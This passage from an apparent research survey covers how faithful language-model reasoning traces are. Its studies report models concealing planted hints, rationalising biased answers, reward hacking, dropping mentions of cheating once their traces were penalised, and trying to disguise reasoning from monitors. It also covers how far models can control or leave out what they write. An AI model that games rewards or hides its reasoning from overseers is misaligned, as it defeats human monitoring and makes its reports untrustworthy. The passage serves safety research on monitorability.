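Mehta also reports that this instruction raised the rate of mentions to 100%, and that models told to report hints did so 68.2% of the time when the question contained none. Both numbers may reflect the grading method more than the models' behavior. Mehta's software counted a mention whenever a response contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "hint", "notice" and "observe", so it would have counted "I notice no hints in this question" as reporting a hint.

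More careful graders also disagree. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three of them to the 10,276 traces from *Lie to Me*. A search for 38 patterns of wording gave an admission rate of 74.4%. The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the traces it had not matched, gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, the third grader, gave 69.7%. The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve with the combined method, at 98.9%, and seventh when Claude graded, at 68.3%.

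The graders differed most over the professor's hint, where the combined method found 97.3% of the traces faithful and Claude found 53.9% faithful. In a typical case from Young, the trace notes that the professor suggested B, then says that the model also arrives at B after careful analysis of the chemistry. A search for phrases counts this as a mention. Claude was looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint, and judged that the trace presented the professor's suggestion as incidental.

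Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for someone who wants to know what produced the answer. The test keeps only answers that moved to the hinted option, so a model's claim that it reached that option independently is probably false, even if it mentioned the professor one sentence earlier. A tester should decide in advance whether an explanation must mention the hint or give it as a reason, and apply that rule throughout. Young recommends using at least two graders and reporting the range of their results. He had no human judgements to check his own three graders against.

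### Planted hints are not typical influences

The form of a hint can affect how often models acknowledge it as much as the choice of model does. In the mathematics problems of *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged a correct hint in their reasoning traces more than 80% of the time when it was an equation. When it was a bare answer, the rate was often below 10%, although the hint still improved accuracy. A model can work an equation into its reasoning but use a bare answer without any working.

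Many real influences on a model's answer are never stated in its input. A model may favour whichever CV comes first in a file, for example, but the file contains no sentence about order for the trace to quote. The closest equivalent in hint experiments is a pattern. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put black squares beside the correct options in some worked examples and, in the real question, beside an option that the model had not originally chosen. When the squares changed the answer of the small models they tested, the trace almost never mentioned them. Tests with explicit hints may therefore overstate how well models report subtler influences. Other researchers object that hint tests understate how informative traces are, because a model can follow a simple hint without any working.

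### An omission need not be concealment

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have confused unfaithful accounts with incomplete ones. An account may describe part of the process correctly and still leave out the hint. To test this, they had each model write many traces for the same hinted question. They reasoned that if a trace omits the hint only because it is incomplete, another trace should eventually include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces would mention it rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was the black squares or an answer in attached data, extra traces made little difference.

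The argument therefore works for some hints and some models. It also gives users limited reassurance, because they normally have only one explanation and cannot tell whether it left something out. However, Zaman and Srivastava show that a hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it, so an explanation that leaves something out may still include reasoning that affected the answer.

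Luo and colleagues call an account incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Barez and colleagues describe a case that goes beyond incompleteness, from the study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. The model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result to 4. The diagram of its computation showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to choose the 0.8. The model did not do the calculation in the order it wrote, and a reader would be wrong to rely on the 0.8.

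Training seems to affect which of these a model produces. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it. It typically worked out the right answer, noted that the planted one differed, and wrote that it would give the planted one anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to look for a derivation that ended at the planted answer and present this as its own. The result comes from a single family of models, but it suggests that a model can learn to omit an influence without anyone having trained it to hide one.

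### Unfaithful reasoning on unaltered questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also give misleading accounts of their reasoning on ordinary questions that contain no trap. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, and put every question to each model ten times.

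In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then the reverse. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes to the second, but it answered no 126 times out of 200. In the example the researchers print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was inclined to answer no and produced an argument to fit.

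Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across that group of questions, and erred in the direction of that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning trace. The Claude figure is compatible with the 25% admission rate that Chen and colleagues found for the same model, because Chen and colleagues looked only at answers that a hint had changed. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, most of which may have involved no bias for the model to report.

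Rewording a question might also produce these pairs by leading a model to recall different facts and so honestly reach a different answer. In many of the pairs the model did cite different facts, such as two release dates for one film. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model kept to the same facts and changed only the argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began. Ambiguous questions had inflated their early results, and removing them lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

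They found a second kind of unfaithful reasoning in problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger *n*, though it had shown no such examination, and gave the correct answer, 1. When the researchers gave the same model this step in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid. A mathematician could have found that gap by reading the trace once, but the tendency to answer no to the geography questions is visible only when someone asks each question both ways round.

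## Changing the question or the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

Arcuschin and colleagues saw the models' lean towards "no" only because they asked each question both ways round. A tester can check almost any explanation in a similar way, by changing something the model said was important and asking again. This needs no artificial hint and works in an ordinary chat window. A tester with the full reasoning trace can edit it instead, to see whether the answer depends on it. With the model's weights, a tester can also look for the answer inside the model before the trace is finished.

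### Changing a factor in the question

The test on the question has four steps:

1. Ask for an answer and an explanation, and list the factors that the model calls decisive and any that it dismisses.
2. Write down what should happen to the answer, if the explanation is right, when each factor changes.
3. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and ask again in a new conversation.
4. Ask each version many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

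Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low and that the postcode played no part. To test this, the bank submits each version of the application 20 times. The model refuses the original 18 times, a version with a much higher income 17 times, and a version with only the postcode changed 6 times. If the explanation were right, the higher income would have reduced the refusals and the new postcode would not have, so the explanation is wrong about both. The bank needs to repeat each test because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model's explanations can vary from one run to the next, just as its answers do.

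Pres and colleagues put this kind of test into a general formula:

consistency = 1[R → S] − 1

R is a statement about the two questions, such as "they differ only in that the second applicant earns much more". S is a statement about the two answers, such as "the model refused the first and approved the second". The bracket equals 1 when "if R, then S" is true and 0 when it is false, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. An average of −0.3 over 100 pairs means that 30 were inconsistent. A pair for which R is false also scores 0, so the tester has to choose pairs for which the explanation yields a prediction. Pres and colleagues apply the idea to a reasoning trace by changing whatever was decisive according to the trace and checking whether the trace accounts for the model's behaviour on both versions. They also propose training models on such scores, but warn that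 a model could score well by giving cautious answers that never conflict.

If the answer changes as predicted, the factor probably does matter for questions like this one. The model may still have used other factors that nobody tested, and the result doesn't show how it used this one. If the answer stays the same, the explanation may have overstated the factor, or another factor may have been enough to produce the same answer. For example, an applicant's low income and high debts might each be enough for a refusal, so raising the income alone would change nothing even though the model had taken it into account. The tester can check this by raising the income and lowering the debts together. The explanation fails most clearly when the answer changes in response to a factor that the explanation dismissed or never mentioned.

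Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of such a failure. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages, but never their gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. It still never cited gender, and in one explanation it credited her with more life and work experience.

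Matton and colleagues developed this into a measurement by calculating two numbers for each factor in a question. The first is the factor's effect, or how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes. To calculate it, they multiply each possible answer's new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add up the results. In the nurse example, the swap raised the first candidate from 26% to 70% and lowered the second from 74% to 30%, so the effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42. If the swap had not changed the probabilities, the effect would be 0. The second number is the share of the model's explanations that cite the factor as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the factors in a question, so it is high when the model mostly cites the factors that change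 its answers.

They applied this to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, using GPT-4o to list the factors and rewrite the questions. On the stereotype questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. For example, the range for GPT-3.5's 0.75 is 0.42 to 1.00.

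The individual factors are more informative than the scores. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One man checked the oven, the other asked for help with measurements, and the models were asked who was "generally incompetent". They nearly always replied that they could not tell, and the GPT models attributed this to the ambiguity of the men's actions. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, which left it just as ambiguous, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their training to avoid stereotypes, but their explanations did not mention this. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which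 had little effect.

A user can also let the model choose what to change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open-weight models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would reverse their own classification, and then classify the edited text. The edit serves as the model's explanation of what decided its classification, and the last step tests that explanation. The share of edits that reversed the classification rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to identify their key reasons before editing produced smaller edits that better matched the passages people had marked as important, but those edits reversed the classification less often, so they described the models less well. The bank could ask its model for the smallest change that would turn the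 refusal into an approval, and then submit the changed application to see whether the model approves it.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that changing one factor at a time cannot test explanations that involve combinations of factors. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, as when they applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent patients. They instead used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients who differed in one or two features.

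Five other models acted as predictors. They saw the tested model's answer for the first record and had to predict its answer for the second, once without its explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should help them. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

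If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some of the best evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident, though the measured benefit depended on how the researchers had changed the questions.

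An explanation that helps on average can still badly mislead in a particular case. For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these pairs, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

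When the task was to predict someone's income, the explanations were misleading most often if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age did not affect the rate, so hidden bias was not the main source of misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

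Anyone who can send questions to a model can run all of these tests that change the question, even on commercial models that hide their reasoning. The main burden is the number of times the tests must be repeated.

### Changing the reasoning trace

Tests on the trace address a narrower question, whether the model uses its written working to reach the answer. The tester needs the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an altered copy. In practice, outsiders can do this only with open-weight models. The steps are:

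1. Have the model answer a question, and save the trace.
2. Alter the trace by cutting it short, putting a mistake into one step, rewording it, or replacing it with a trace from another attempt.
3. Have the model continue from the altered trace to an answer.
4. Repeat this with many traces and count how often the answer changes.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of these tests, using an Anthropic model that wrote about four sentences of reasoning when asked. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed "24%" in its reasoning to "20%" and let it continue. It worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The figure in the question was still 24%, so the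 model had relied on the edited reasoning.

How much the model relied on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models generally relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did.

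Two other tests examined whether the reasoning might help in ways a reader could not see. Rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. Replacing it with a row of dots of similar length made the answers no more accurate than omitting it, which suggests that the benefit did not come merely from extra computation. These results are from 2023 and may not hold for current models.

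If inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changes the answer, the model uses that reasoning, though it may also use things it doesn't write down. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it before writing the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after the model has reached an answer may still be faithful, since it may correctly describe how the model got there. They had no independent record of the model's computation to check it against.

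### Harder questions make the trace matter more

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used the insertion test to study why reliance on the trace varies so much. They took correct multi-step answers from three small open-weight models, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

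| Model | School maths problems | Exam questions in many subjects | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The errors affected Gemma and Llama more on the question sets that were harder for them. On easy problems, they usually still reached the right answer. The third model, which was trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was affected much less and did not show the same pattern across question sets.

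The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the errors in the maths problems were wrong numbers and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also put wrong numbers into a set of hard arithmetic problems. Gemma then gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on the school maths problems. On puzzles from the same collection about logical expressions and counting objects, wrong numbers led to wrong answers only 16% to 19% of the time, apparently because the numbers had less to do with the task. The exam questions are better evidence because they all had the same format and the same kinds of error. Gemma's rate of wrong answers on them still ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

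The automatic scoring also exaggerated the effect on the hard puzzles by marking some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample that two people checked by hand, the rates were 0% for school maths, 15% for the exam questions and 24% for the puzzles. The three tasks rank in the same order as under automatic scoring, but the differences between them are smaller.

Jia and Mu call the trace "decorative" on easy questions, which may go too far. The model can reach the right answer by ignoring the error or by correcting it, and if it corrects the error, it is clearly using the trace. They could not reliably tell the two apart. The share of these continuations classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the classifying model. They also stress that the test measures only the trace's effect on the answer. A trace with no effect could still describe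 the model's computation correctly.

A model may also refuse to answer, and for some requests the trace largely determines whether it does. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four open-weight models 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each request, a model wrote five traces, then five replies from each trace. Each reply received a score from 0 for refusing to 1 for complying fully, and the researchers compared how much the scores varied across all replies to a request and among replies from the same trace. If every reply from one trace scores 0 and every reply from another scores 1, the scores vary a great deal for the request but not at all for either trace.

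Many requests came close to this pattern. In all four models, replies generated from the same trace varied much less than replies to the same request. For gpt-oss-20b, the trace almost completely determined the outcome, although this model refused most of the requests whatever reasoning it wrote. The models therefore had not always decided before they began to reason. But many traces probably end by stating the decision, and that statement would settle the reply even if the reasons before it had played no part. To find out which reasons mattered, a tester would have to change them one at a time.

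### Finding the answer before the trace ends

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the answer in its activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe, a small program that learns to use the model's activations so far to predict which of four options it will finally choose. They also cut the reasoning trace short at various points and made the model answer immediately, and they had another model read the unfinished trace and judge whether it had indicated an answer yet.

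On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept pace with the signs inside the model, but a moderate gap remained for gpt-oss-120b.

One of the easy questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On another question, about a line of Python 3 code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and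 its confidence rose to about 90%. The prediction then moved to the correct answer at about the same time as the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

The researchers also examined the moments when a model writes that it should reconsider or has just realised something. These were about half as common, per step, in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in other traces. Many of these moments therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, but a line such as "wait, let me reconsider" does not prove it, because such lines also appeared in the confident traces. They also did not reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction.

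If the probe finds the answer early, the rest of the trace probably did little to decide it. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. The written reasons could still be true, since a person can recognise an answer at once and then give good reasons for it. A probe could also pick up information that the model isn't using, though the forced answers make this less likely because they come from the model itself. If confidence builds gradually, the reasoning probably helps determine the answer, but the trace may still leave out an important influence. The reader model was also instructed to name an answer only once the trace had indicated one, which may partly explain its delay.

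### Judging which steps mattered by reading them

The two similar-looking lines from the earlier geometry problem, which had very different effects, come from a study by Du and colleagues of whether a reader can tell which steps of a trace are important. They took the same measurement at every step of many traces for mathematics problems, with 50 continuations each time. They counted a step as important if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. For their main model, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

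They then asked other models to read the traces and pick out the important steps. The best of these, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of what the measurements would have allowed. Training readers for the task helped mainly when the original answer was wrong. Of the steps that the better trained readers ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were important if the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% if it was right. Mistakes may be easier to spot. In many wrong solutions, the important step was also the last one, where the model stated an answer that its working had not led to.

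Du and colleagues did not test human readers. People might do better, but they would have the same text to work from, without the thousands of examples the trained models had.

The same measurement showed that a trace can mention a hint without the mention having any effect. In a test on personal disputes, 58% of the traces contained at least one important step. That share fell to 15% when the researchers added a cue towards one verdict, because the model was usually already bound to follow the cue before it wrote anything.

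A step can be necessary to the argument even if writing it down doesn't make the right answer any more likely. For example, the answer may depend on a sum that the model would work out in every attempt. Someone checking the argument should still read that step. To learn which steps changed the outcome, they would need a model they can run themselves and a lot of computing power, since testing a trace of 300 steps takes 15,000 continuations.

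## Judging when written reasoning can be relied on

Hardly anyone will run 15,000 continuations to check one answer, so most people who have a model's trace will just read it. Researchers disagree about how much a reader can learn that way. Some warn against treating a trace as an explanation at all. Others reply that a reader can learn a great deal from a trace when the task is difficult, even if the model left things out.

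### The warning against treating a trace as an explanation

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces, and estimated that 244 of them treated the trace as a way to see how the model works. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where mistakes are dangerous. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

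Much of the evidence that written reasoning can be unreliable comes from tests with planted hints, which models often follow without mentioning them. The reasoning can also be unreliable when there is no hint. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. If those sides are 5 and 12, using 16 would give a perimeter of 33, but the model gives the correct answer, 30. It never mentions the mistake, so at least part of the calculation took place outside the text.

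Barez and colleagues call a reasoning trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound by the standards of its field, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the trace discloses every relevant cause of the answer. They do not expect a line of text for every operation in the model. To check whether the answer depends on a statement, they suggest replacing the statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant.

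This standard is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because it requires the reasoning to be sound, and that requirement is not always useful. Suppose the bank's model writes that it is refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and this is true. The trace correctly reports the cause, which is what the applicant needs, but it would fail the standard because a postcode is a bad reason. Replacing statements with their opposites has the same weakness as inserting mistakes, because a model may correct the false statement and keep its answer.

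The paper's practical advice is milder than its title. It recommends that people keep using traces to communicate with models, find errors and let experts check the work. It opposes accepting a trace as sufficient evidence of how the model reached its answer when nobody has tested it, for example by altering the question or examining the model's activations.

### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

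The best-known reply came a month later from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that readers cannot take everything in a trace at face value, but METR thinks people are wrong to conclude from this that traces are useless for monitoring. It tested whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and the experiments suggested that they might. METR regards the trace primarily as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning, and only secondarily as an account of how the model thinks.

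The scratchpad view follows from how most language models work. To produce one token, the model runs through a fixed series of stages, called layers, which limits how many steps it can take one after another. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but it can't solve a problem with hundreds of steps that each depend on the last. To solve such a problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back when it produces later tokens, and anyone with the trace can read them too.

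Most planted hints are easy to use, since a model can follow one without working anything out. On this view, the low admission rates show that models can leave out influences that took no work to use. The rates are much weaker evidence about whether a model could leave out a long calculation or a plan.

Reasoning traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task, according to METR's summary (2025) of a study by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). The researchers took set-ups from earlier studies and made the behaviour that the monitor was looking for harder, so that the model had to write out its reasoning to do it. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult science question from GPQA while making its reasoning look like it belonged to a different science. A monitor then rated its confidence that the response contained reasoning from a second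 subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to get past the monitor without help.

This is stronger evidence than a test of whether models happen to mention something, because the researchers had told the models to hide it. But it covers only a few settings, and the models date from 2025.

At the end of that year, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took broader measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using three kinds of test they had built. The monitor has to detect the effect of a change to the input in the first kind, a step the model took in the second, and a property of the result in the third. They found that models of the time were fairly monitorable, and more so when the models reasoned for longer. Asking a model follow-up questions about its reasoning also helped the monitor. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which presents the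 same work, reading the reasoning traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

### Where they really disagree

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides want to learn different things from the trace. Bürger and colleagues class the experiment with disguised subjects as a test of process, meaning the steps a model took or the topics it was reasoning about, whereas hint tests concern what influenced the answer. A model that solves a chemistry problem will probably have to write some chemistry, whether or not it mentions the hint that a professor favoured option B.

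A hospital that wants to know whether its model treats men and women differently is therefore asking the kind of question for which traces are least reliable. Emmons and colleagues accept that unfaithful traces are a problem for anyone auditing a model for bias. They defend using traces for a different purpose: catching a model while it works towards something seriously harmful. They expect many such harms to require long, multi-step reasoning.

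The two sides still disagree about whether a trace contains what an overseer needs to know just because the model cannot do the task without it. The medical cases of Bürger and colleagues suggest that it may not, since the models needed their traces but almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex. They needed the trace as a whole to narrow down the possible diseases, but not a line about the patient's sex, because a fact like that can affect the choice between two candidates within the computation for a few tokens.

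So it matters which part of the trace the model needed. A loan model may have to write out a long calculation of debts and repayments, and an auditor can learn from it how the model handled the money but may still find nothing about why the model required a larger margin of safety from this applicant than from the last one. Bürger and colleagues propose sorting traces into several levels of necessity instead of asking only whether a trace is necessary. They note that researchers have explored only a few combinations of level and question type.

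The other open question is which harmful behaviours require a model to write out its reasoning. That depends on how much it can do without writing, which has changed a good deal since 2025.

### How training can spoil a trace

Even a trace that a model needs can become less informative if developers train the model to write it differently. In reinforcement learning, developers normally score only the result of each attempt. The model can then write whatever helps it reach a good result, even if the trace contains mistakes, rude remarks or plans to cheat.

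Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied what happens when the score also depends on the trace. Their reasoning model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. It often wrote in its trace that it was going to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the trace. The researchers then lowered the score whenever the second model found such a statement. The model kept cheating and mostly just wrote about it less, so the second model caught it less often.

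The model could reduce the penalty by giving up cheating and losing the points it earned, or by leaving out the sentence about cheating and continuing to cheat without losing any points. This doesn't require a wish to deceive, because training favours whichever attempts score higher.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on a similar case from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the trace had affected the score. Over the course of training, features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, while words about cheating became 61% less common in the traces. Cheating went unmentioned in 11.2% of the cases where it occurred at the start of training, and in 36.4% by the end.

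If cheating rose by the same 26%, from 100 cases to 126, these percentages would mean that the silent cases rose from about 11 to 46, while the cases with some mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the number of traces that mentioned cheating would have seen a slight improvement while the model was cheating more.

In a comparable Google run where the trace did not affect the score, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so scoring the traces probably caused the drop. Even at the end of the run that scored them, the model still mentioned the cheating in nearly two-thirds of cases, so the traces were much less reliable but still had some value.

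Developers can also put training pressure on reasoning traces by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its systems had scored the traces of several models during training, against its own policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, assessed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

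Some risks remain even if developers never score traces. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several. One is that the same model writes both the trace and the reply, so habits it learns for the reply can spread to the trace. If training teaches a model never to mention a shortcut to the user, the model may also stop mentioning it in the trace. Another risk, which is the paper's subject, is a scoring rule that fails to capture what the developers wanted.

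This gives developers a reason to leave traces unpolished. Training a model to write polite, tidy traces free of bad intentions would make them more pleasant to read, but their good appearance would then be weak evidence about the model. OpenAI has an "ongoing commitment" not to train the traces of its strongest reasoning models directly in this way. Hiding the traces from customers makes that commitment easier to keep, because customers would otherwise see the unpolished text.

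Some researchers think that the right kind of training could improve traces instead. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a method that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. It uses a quantity called mutual information:

information in the trace = uncertainty about the output without the trace − uncertainty about it with the trace

If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, a trace that shows which it will do carries one bit of information, the maximum possible. A trace that is equally likely to precede either outcome carries none. The training method uses no monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for satisfying one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces were hard to monitor because earlier training had compressed them, had taught the model to get past a monitor, or had used artificial documents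 that produced the same effect. Monitorability improved in all three, and the method also helped with models that had not been made hard to monitor.

The method rewards traces that let an observer predict the output, but a trace can do that without reporting the output's cause, as with the model that favoured the first CV in the file. This kind of training may therefore help someone trying to stop harmful actions more than it helps a job applicant who wants to know why they were turned down.

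### How well models can control what they write

A model that can control what goes into its trace might leave out the part an overseer needs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well 13 reasoning models could control their traces when asked. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks paired a problem from an existing test with one instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability was the share of traces in which it followed the instruction.

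The scores for the strongest models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction, and often noted in the trace that they were breaking it but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. The researchers took this as good news, since a model that cannot keep its trace in lowercase probably cannot keep a bad intention out of it either. They acknowledged that following an odd instruction is only a proxy for whether a model with its own reasons to hide something could do so.

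Larger models had more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning. In one small OLMo-3 model trained on mathematics, the score dropped more than tenfold.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the testing report published with the model in September 2026, compares traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, had more control than any current model. The low scores in March therefore did not hold for every strong model at the time.

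OpenAI has since changed its account of the causes as well. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. The March result for OLMo-3 was the opposite, but it came from one small model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. The effect probably depends on the training tasks, so knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning is not enough to predict whether the model's traces got better or worse.

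The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its own tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting particular content from their reasoning when explicitly told to, but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's report has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

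### Reasoning that models do not write down

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning does not need to control its trace. AISI measures this ability with mathematics problems that a model must answer without showing any working, and rates each problem by how long it would take a student who is good at competition mathematics. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates. When GPT-6 Astra came out, AISI cautioned that an earlier estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

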